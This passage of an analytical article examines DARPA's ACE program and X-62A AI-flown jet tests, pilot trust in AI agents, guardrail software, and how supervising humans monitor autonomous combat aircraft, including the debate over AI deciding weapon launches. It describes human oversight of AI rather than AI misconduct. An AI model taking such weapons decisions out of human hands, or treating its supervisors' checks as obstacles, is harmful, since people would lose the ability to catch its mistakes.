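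The Air Force and DARPA would not release the win–loss record, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Ryan Hefron, who had succeeded Javorsek as program manager, said that asking who won missed the nuance of the testing, which was meant to show that the team could test such agents safely. This is a reasonable aim for a first test, but whether a pilot over-trusts an AI depends partly on which of them performs better, and the record would have been the most direct public evidence of that. Officials said only that the agents performed well. By the following May, some versions were beating human pilots, according to an Associated Press report.

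The flights also left out much of what makes combat uncertain. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A had no real sensors feeding the AI, no contested environment and no uncooperative adversaries. Human operators locked on to the targets. The flights therefore showed that the AI could maneuver a real jet safely around another aircraft when it knew where that aircraft was.

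General Mark Kelly, who had recently retired as head of Air Combat Command, had insisted that fighter pilots be completely satisfied that AI wingmen were safe and trustworthy before the Air Force bought thousands of them. Otherwise, he said, pilots would resist the technology. Valpiani also pointed out that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

### Kendall's flight and the decision to fire

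On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour. The AI flew at more than 550 mph, pulled five g, and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16 playing the enemy. A safety pilot sat behind Kendall, and neither touched the controls during the test runs, according to Hatch and Kozaitis's Air Force account, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*.

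After the flight, Kendall expressed more trust in the AI than any of the test pilots had. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, reported for the Associated Press that Kendall had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. Arms-control experts and humanitarian groups oppose giving machines that decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned of "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software" and wants an urgent international response. Kendall replied that humans will always oversee the use of weapons.

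That reply leaves open whether oversight means approving each launch or supervising with the option to intervene. In the first case, the AI recommends and a person decides. In the second, the AI can decide, and the person's trust determines how closely they check it. A supervisor who trusts the AI too much may approve a bad shot or fail to stop one.

The flight gives little support to Kendall's conclusion. FlightGlobal quotes the Air Force as saying that Kendall completed a series of test points, "parts of an aerial dogfight". The AI had to maneuver against a known opponent. Deciding whether to fire also requires identifying the target, judging whether an attack is lawful and weighing the risk to others, none of which the flight tested. Unlike Banger, who trusted the AI to aim after watching it do so, Kendall trusted it with a different kind of decision from the maneuvering he had watched.

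Kendall was also likely to come away convinced. The Air Force was already planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled unmanned warplanes, and he had come to Edwards partly to express confidence in the technology publicly. He said that he had felt no apprehension and that the flight had "reinforced my belief" in the technology. Engineers at Johns Hopkins APL had been preparing for the flight since April with what the lab calls a battery of tests. Because Kendall was a committed supporter who expected the flight to go well, and specialists had carefully rehearsed it, the flight can reveal little about whether his trust was well calibrated.

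The ride exposed Kendall to some real danger, which few of the people in XAI's user studies faced. It suggests that he trusted the AI, safety system and safety pilot together to bring him back. It provides almost no evidence about the trust of line pilots, who might have to fly with the software repeatedly in worse conditions.

### Flights since 2024

In September 2024, the Test Pilot School tried a different approach to safety on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that lets a pilot or an AI fly freely until the aircraft nears a limit, then gradually mixes in a safe maneuver. The aircraft receives the command

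*u* = (1 − λ) × *operator's command* + λ × *backup command*

where λ is the software's share of control. To set λ, the software simulates a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the safety margin *h* that the aircraft would keep while flying it. It then uses λ = *e*<sup>−β*h*</sup>, where β sets how sharply the software steps in. With an invented β of 1, its share of control is 5 percent at a margin of 3, about 50 percent at 0.7, and 100 percent at zero.

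The school flew 14 test points over five flights, with pilots trying to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The software kept the jet within its altitude and airspace limits but let it exceed the g limits by fractions of a g, because the software's model simplified how the real controls responded. When a pilot kept pushing toward an altitude limit, the jet bounced gently up and down as control shifted back and forth.

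Such guardrails reduce how much a pilot needs to trust an AI agent. If the software can reliably keep the jet from hitting the ground, the pilot need not rely on the agent for that. But a human was flying in all of these tests, so they did not show how well the guardrails would constrain an AI agent. The guardrails also don't prevent poor tactics that stay within the limits.

Pilots encountered unfamiliar tactics in Have Remy, a project on dodging missiles that students at the Test Pilot School ran with Lockheed Martin. The team trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations and randomly varied the conditions so that real flight would fall within the range the agents had practiced. Varying the conditions addresses the weakness Charles River found in its Amidar agent, which had memorized its usual situations. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about half a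 dozen flights in the fall of 2025. Lockheed made the project public in February 2026.

James Wang, a flight test engineer who rode in the front seat, told Aerospace America that one flight was "extremely nauseating". Once, when the agent needed to turn left, it banked right and pushed the nose away, so the crew floated out of their seats. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that most maneuvers were expected, but that the agents sometimes made moves a pilot would not recognize as missile evasion. The trade-off between novelty and explainability matters in the cockpit because a pilot who does not recognize a maneuver cannot easily tell a clever escape from a mistake, and has seconds to decide whether to intervene.

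Have Remy did not determine which of these the odd maneuvers were. Its participants stressed that they were testing whether skills from simulation carried over to real flight, and they agreed that the skills did. Some of the simulated missiles were impossible to avoid, so the number of escapes was not the measure of success. In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*, Lockheed's OJ Sanchez nevertheless presented the project as a way to make people comfortable with AI, which would be the wrong goal for a crew whose agent had just made a mistake.

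In April 2026, in a program called HAVE HEAT, Lockheed's AI used a real infrared sensor to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that the AI locked on to the target itself, a task human operators had done in the 2023 dogfights. This removed one of the main limits of those dogfights and brings the AI a step closer to the decision Kendall spoke of, since it now finds the target as well as flying toward it. Intercepting a T-38 on a test range is still much easier than picking out an enemy among friendly and civilian aircraft. A parallel program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

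Until 2026, all of these flights used a single jet. The Air Force and DARPA have since converted a group of standard F-16s under a program called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an AI agent was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and that the pilot could change between human and AI control with a switch. More aircraft should provide more flight hours, which Javorsek had identified as the main shortage in air combat AI. They could also give more pilots first-hand experience of the agents' failures and successes.

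Valpiani, by then a DARPA program manager, said in the announcement that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) describes the VENOM pilots' job as sitting in the cockpit and monitoring the agent. ACE's mission commander would have much less attention to spare for monitoring the agent.

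## Measuring and adjusting pilots' trust in flight

ACE used dogfights to test how well the AI could fly, and relied largely on the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory to study whether pilots trusted it. The lab's founder, Tom Schnell, had been recording pilots' physical responses for more than a decade. His team gave pilots a rough version of the mission commander's job, in which they rode through dogfights in an aircraft that an AI agent seemed to be flying while a second task kept them busy.

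### The Iowa experiments

The laboratory used the L-29 Delfin, an old two-seat jet trainer. The evaluation pilot, whose trust the researchers were studying, sat in the back, did a battle-management task, and could take over from the AI at any time. The researchers tracked where the pilot's head and eyes pointed, estimated mental workload from physiological sensors, and recorded the task score and any takeovers.

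In the early flights, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands so that the AI appeared to be flying, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. This let the researchers study trust before letting experimental software fly a jet with people on board. It also exposed the evaluation pilots to real g-forces, which a simulator can't produce. If the evaluation pilots believed the AI was flying, their glances and takeovers are still evidence of how much they trusted it.

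The arrangement makes the results harder to interpret. The safety pilot may have smoothed out jerky commands, and would presumably have refused any that endangered the aircraft, so the evaluation pilot saw the AI's flying without some of its worst faults. The evaluation pilot also knew that a trained pilot was sitting in front, so one who stayed calm might have trusted that pilot more than the AI, just as the X-62A's safety pilots could rely on its safety trips. Because a human was flying, the experiments could show little about whether trust matched the reliability of an AI in full control.

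DARPA planned a more direct test using the X-62A, which AI agents actually fly. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School hosted a "Trust Capstone" event, which used simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. Trust-calibration flights in the X-62A were to follow later that year. AI eventually flew the L-29s too. The Aviationist's *Battle Manager-Pilot Commands AI-controlled Aircraft In Real Time During Skunk Works Test* (2024) describes a human battle manager using a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. But the battle manager rode in a different aircraft, and so was at less risk from a bad maneuver than someone in the back seat of an L-29 would be.

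The Iowa team also ran simulator sessions. New Yorker writer Sue Halpern watched one in May 2021, and Low (2022) reposted her account in *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*. An Air National Guard pilot played a simple video game, in which eight blue planes had to shoot down eight red ones, while an AI flew his simulated aircraft. He did not know that the researchers had set up some dogfights for him to win and others to put him in danger. This gave them a standard for judging his decisions, much as Charles River's planted flaws did in StarCraft.

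Katharine Woodruff, a researcher working with SoarTech, told Halpern that most pilots trusted the AI when it behaved appropriately and took over when it didn't. One exception was a pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft and deeply distrusted the technology. Another was the pilot Halpern watched, who stopped a fight when he was in no immediate danger and explained afterward, "I wanted to basically figure out my limits with the A.I." A graduate student who had helped design the experiment told him that he had violated its construct, and that the team would need to push his behavior in the opposite direction to make him a battle manager.

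The student was right that the AI was doing well enough at that moment. But the pilot had less than an hour's experience with it, and testing when to step in is a sensible way to build a mental model. An early takeover may reflect curiosity as much as distrust. It also had no consequences for him, since stopping a fight only reset the computer. He never had to fly on from the same position, so the session couldn't show whether he would have done better than the AI, a comparison the three-quantity test requires.

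### What the indicators measure

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, asked whether a computer could measure trust during a live dogfight. The Test Pilot School funded the study and supplied nine evaluation pilots. The pilots went through nine live-flight scenarios, doing a mission manager's task while monitoring an agent that controlled their aircraft against an adversary.

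The researchers identified three potential indicators of trust: disengagement of the AI, the cross-check ratio and mental workload. Traditional questionnaires supported these indicators. The cross-check ratio measures how much a pilot checks on the AI while doing another task. Javorsek described the comparison as time spent looking out of the window against time spent on battle management. For example, if a pilot looked outside for 15 seconds and worked on the task for 45, the ratio would be one to three. A pilot who distrusts the AI should look up more often and for longer.

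Measuring trust during a flight improved on asking people about it afterward, when they may have forgotten how it changed. But the study was small. Even if every pilot flew all nine scenarios, the 81 fights would come from only nine people. They were expert test pilots, who are trained to evaluate unfamiliar aircraft and may watch an AI differently from a squadron pilot.

Highland and colleagues left to future work the question of whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. A low cross-check ratio could mean that the pilot had learned that the AI handles this kind of fight well, or that the pilot had become absorbed in the other task and forgotten about the aircraft. To tell these apart, researchers need a separate measure of how well the AI is flying. SoarTech's first phase of work similarly stopped at measuring and modeling pilots' trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects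 SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) describes the next step as comparing that trust with the AI's capabilities.

Workload is an even less specific sign of trust. A pilot may work harder because they distrust the AI and keep checking it, or because the enemy is close behind. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis that Schnell supervised, Thompson (2022) set out to identify how workload depends on the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, and the tasks and information in the cockpit. Without such a baseline, a computer could misclassify a hard phase of the fight as a loss of trust.

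Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) raise a further objection to physiological sensors in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a paper from the Army's aeromedical laboratory. They argue that the measures suited to high-demand flying mostly reflect arousal, so they indicate stress better than trust. The problem should be worse in a dogfight, because even a pilot who trusts the AI completely will have a racing heart at several g.

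### Cockpit cues for adjusting trust

Measuring trust was meant to be the first half of a loop. Software would estimate how much the pilot trusted the AI, estimate how much the AI deserved it, and change the display when the two diverged. In his talk on SoarTech's work, Taylor described prototype displays that the company built in virtual reality, drawing on interviews with pilots. They overlaid the following cues on the usual flight information in a head-mounted display:

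- A situation indicator showed whether the aircraft was offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way the fight was going. The AI itself supplied this assessment.
- A win estimate gave the AI's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, for example 75 percent. A separate assessor was to calculate it from the AI's past performance in similar situations.
- A maneuver indicator showed the direction and strength of the AI's next turn some seconds ahead, with a spoken warning if the g-force would exceed a threshold.

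Pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. This fits Okamura and Yamada's advice to show a cue only when trust clearly needs correcting. The win estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor said it had to be reliable to be useful. He thought it would probably have to combine the AI's self-assessment with an outside one. The maneuver warning wasn't fully working when the pilots tried it, and the team expected it to be more useful in real flight, where the pilot feels the turn.

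Even a perfect estimate of the AI's chance of winning would not show whether the pilot would do better. Suppose the AI is in a bad position and the display shows a 30 percent chance of winning. The pilot may want to take over, but if their own chance from the same position is only 20 percent, they should leave the AI in control. The situation indicator has the same weakness. "Defensive" describes the aircraft's position, and the AI may still be the better pilot in a losing fight. If pilots read the label as a warning, it could therefore cause disuse when the aircraft is already in danger.

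The cues also depended on the data the AI's developers could supply, which differed between agents. An agent may reassess the fight several times a second, so SoarTech had to slow the display enough for people to read it. Frequent reassessment particularly limits the warning of the AI's next maneuver. Phil Chu, a science adviser to ACE, said in the article that Low reposted that four seconds' notice would be "a very long time," but an agent may abandon the displayed maneuver before those four seconds are up. A pilot who sees several such reversals may conclude that the AI is erratic, even if each change was an improvement. Taylor warned that the display itself could damage trust in an AI that was performing well.

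Sometimes the display should lower the pilot's trust. If the AI enters a kind of fight it handles badly while the pilot is watching the battle-management task, the display would need to give the pilot a reason to look up and perhaps take over. Taylor cited earlier research in which similar cues had improved trust calibration. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, every type of cue they tried did better than none. Taylor's early findings from SoarTech's own displays were mostly about whether pilots liked the cues and whether the cues worked, and they don't show that pilots' trust became better calibrated.

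### Directing the pilot's attention

Schnell later worked on the related problem of how pilots should divide their attention between watching the AI and doing their other tasks. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a study partly funded under ACE, tested an "attention calibration system." Participants flew through live combat maneuvers while doing non-flying tasks connected with the fight, both with and without the system. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. As in the early L-29 flights, the agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated.

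Task performance and trust rose with the system, and workload fell. If pilots had been checking a dependable AI more than they needed to, the system helped them shift that attention to the battle.

The same three changes could occur in pilots who were becoming complacent, because someone who stops watching the aircraft has more time for other tasks, feels less burdened, and may well report more trust. Higher scores on non-flying tasks therefore can't establish that the pilots had trusted the AI too little before. A stronger test would have the AI make serious mistakes in some fights and record how quickly pilots noticed them with and without the system. If pilots with the system caught the mistakes just as fast as those without it and did better on their other tasks, the system would have improved the calibration of their trust.

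### Javorsek's case for counting takeovers

Javorsek wanted a measure that the Air Force could apply to far more flying than a laboratory could observe. Companies developing self-driving cars report miles per disengagement, the average distance a car covers before a human takes control. ACE recorded the equivalent, time per disengagement, as a major metric. Javorsek later left DARPA to direct operational testing of the F-35, and in his September 2022 talk he proposed hours per disengagement as the measure for all combat aircraft.

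Javorsek argued that the carmakers had succeeded by keeping a human "on the loop", supervising the machine as it drives and able to intervene. Supervised cars can use public roads long before they are ready to drive alone, so companies collect data quickly. The companies also release features one at a time, and drivers get used to each before the next arrives. Javorsek thought the Air Force was trying to skip this stage. He wanted it to begin with features that assist the pilot, such as Death Claw, which automates the last part of aiming the gun. In flight tests on the VISTA in 2017, Death Claw substantially improved performance, and every pilot's comments on it were positive. He said the Air Force had to turn all its crewed aircraft into test aircraft for autonomy to get the thousands of flight hours that more autonomous combat would require.

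The argument for more supervised hours is strong, since a few flights can't reveal rare failures. Trust also changes with experience, and a single experiment captures that change poorly. Wang (2025) reviewed over 200 hours of tests with an optionally piloted aircraft between 2021 and 2023 to study how trust forms, lasts or declines. But more hours won't necessarily bring more trust. Hefron recalled that an automatic ground-collision avoidance system tended to pull up for no reason during testing. It went on to save at least eleven lives, yet test pilots remained wary of it for years. If squadrons fly immature software, its early faults may make their pilots similarly wary.

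Hours per disengagement is a weaker idea, at least when used alone. The number of takeovers depends on the pilot as well as the AI:

*takeovers per hour* = (*AI mistakes per hour* × *share the pilot catches*) + *needless takeovers per hour*

The figures in this table are invented.

| AI's mistakes | Pilot's behavior | Hours per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 hours | Catches 90 percent | 11 |
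| One every 10 hours | Catches 10 percent | 100 |
| One every 100 hours | Catches 90 percent | 111 |
| One every 100 hours | Catches 90 percent and takes over needlessly once every 10 hours | 9 |

A poor AI with a complacent pilot scores almost as well as an AI that makes a tenth as many mistakes with an alert pilot. A good AI with a jumpy pilot scores worst. A program that aimed to improve this score could do so by making pilots less attentive. In the X-62A dogfights, there would have been no events to count, since the test pilots never had to use the safety switch, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

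In the slides, Javorsek acknowledges part of the problem, citing a report by the research organization RAND for the point that miles alone are not enough and operators must be engaged. Gaze data would help, because it can show whether a pilot who didn't take over was watching. Reviewers would also have to count the AI's mistakes in the recordings, including those nobody corrected.

Few interventions can mean that operators trust a system too much. Patriot, an American air defense system that works under human supervision, has been involved in a series of friendly-fire incidents. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, published by the Defense Department information center DSIAC, attributes them to excess trust, which in practice made Patriot a fully autonomous weapon. Its operators could have intervened, and counting how often they did would have made the system look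 dependable.

### What pilots say and what they do

Questionnaires aren't a reliable way around this, because people don't always act on the trust they report. Ranes and colleagues tested 17 Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, on the same desktop cockpit tasks that their laboratory used in its study of transparent displays. Automation could take over any of the four tasks, and the researchers set its reliability at 70 percent in two of the five-minute trials and 90 percent in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and one on their trust in this system after each trial.

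Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust also reported more trust in this system (p = .047). Neither measure of trust predicted how long they kept the automation on, how often they turned it on unprompted, or whether they accepted its offers to help. Their use of the automation depended much more on the task. Aviators handed over fuel management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were more likely to accept an offer of help when their workload was high.

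With 17 participants, the study could have missed a moderate link between stated trust and use, and the participants worked at desktop computers, where they were in no danger. Still, the result fits Lee and See's distinction between an attitude and an act. It also complicates the Iowa findings, because Highland and colleagues had used questionnaires to validate their indicators. The two studies may not conflict, though. The Iowa pilots began with an AI apparently flying their aircraft and had to decide whether to stop it, while the Army aviators had to decide whether to ask for help with a chore. Fear of a bad maneuver could link trust to behavior in the Iowa study but have little influence in the Army one.

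The Army aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 percent reliable. This may have been a reasonable choice rather than poor calibration. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough, and more use of the automation was associated with better scores. If an aviator handling four tasks would have managed only 60 percent on one of them, handing it over was the right choice at either level.

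Researchers have since applied the idea of inferring trust from behavior to drone wingmen. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, cite ACE's eye tracking as an example of measuring trust objectively and in real time. They also describe a preliminary model that classified operators' trust from their gaze. In their own experiment, 28 people, half of them military pilots, directed four simulated drones from an F-16 simulator and rated their trust on a tablet as they went. Much of the physiological data was lost because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the participants' wrist sensors, a problem that could also occur in a real cockpit.

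The gaze model's developers trained it on operators' own ratings of their trust, so it learned to predict stated trust. If stated trust is as weakly related to behavior as it was among the Army aviators, a display that adjusts to the model's output could still be wrong about when a pilot will take over.
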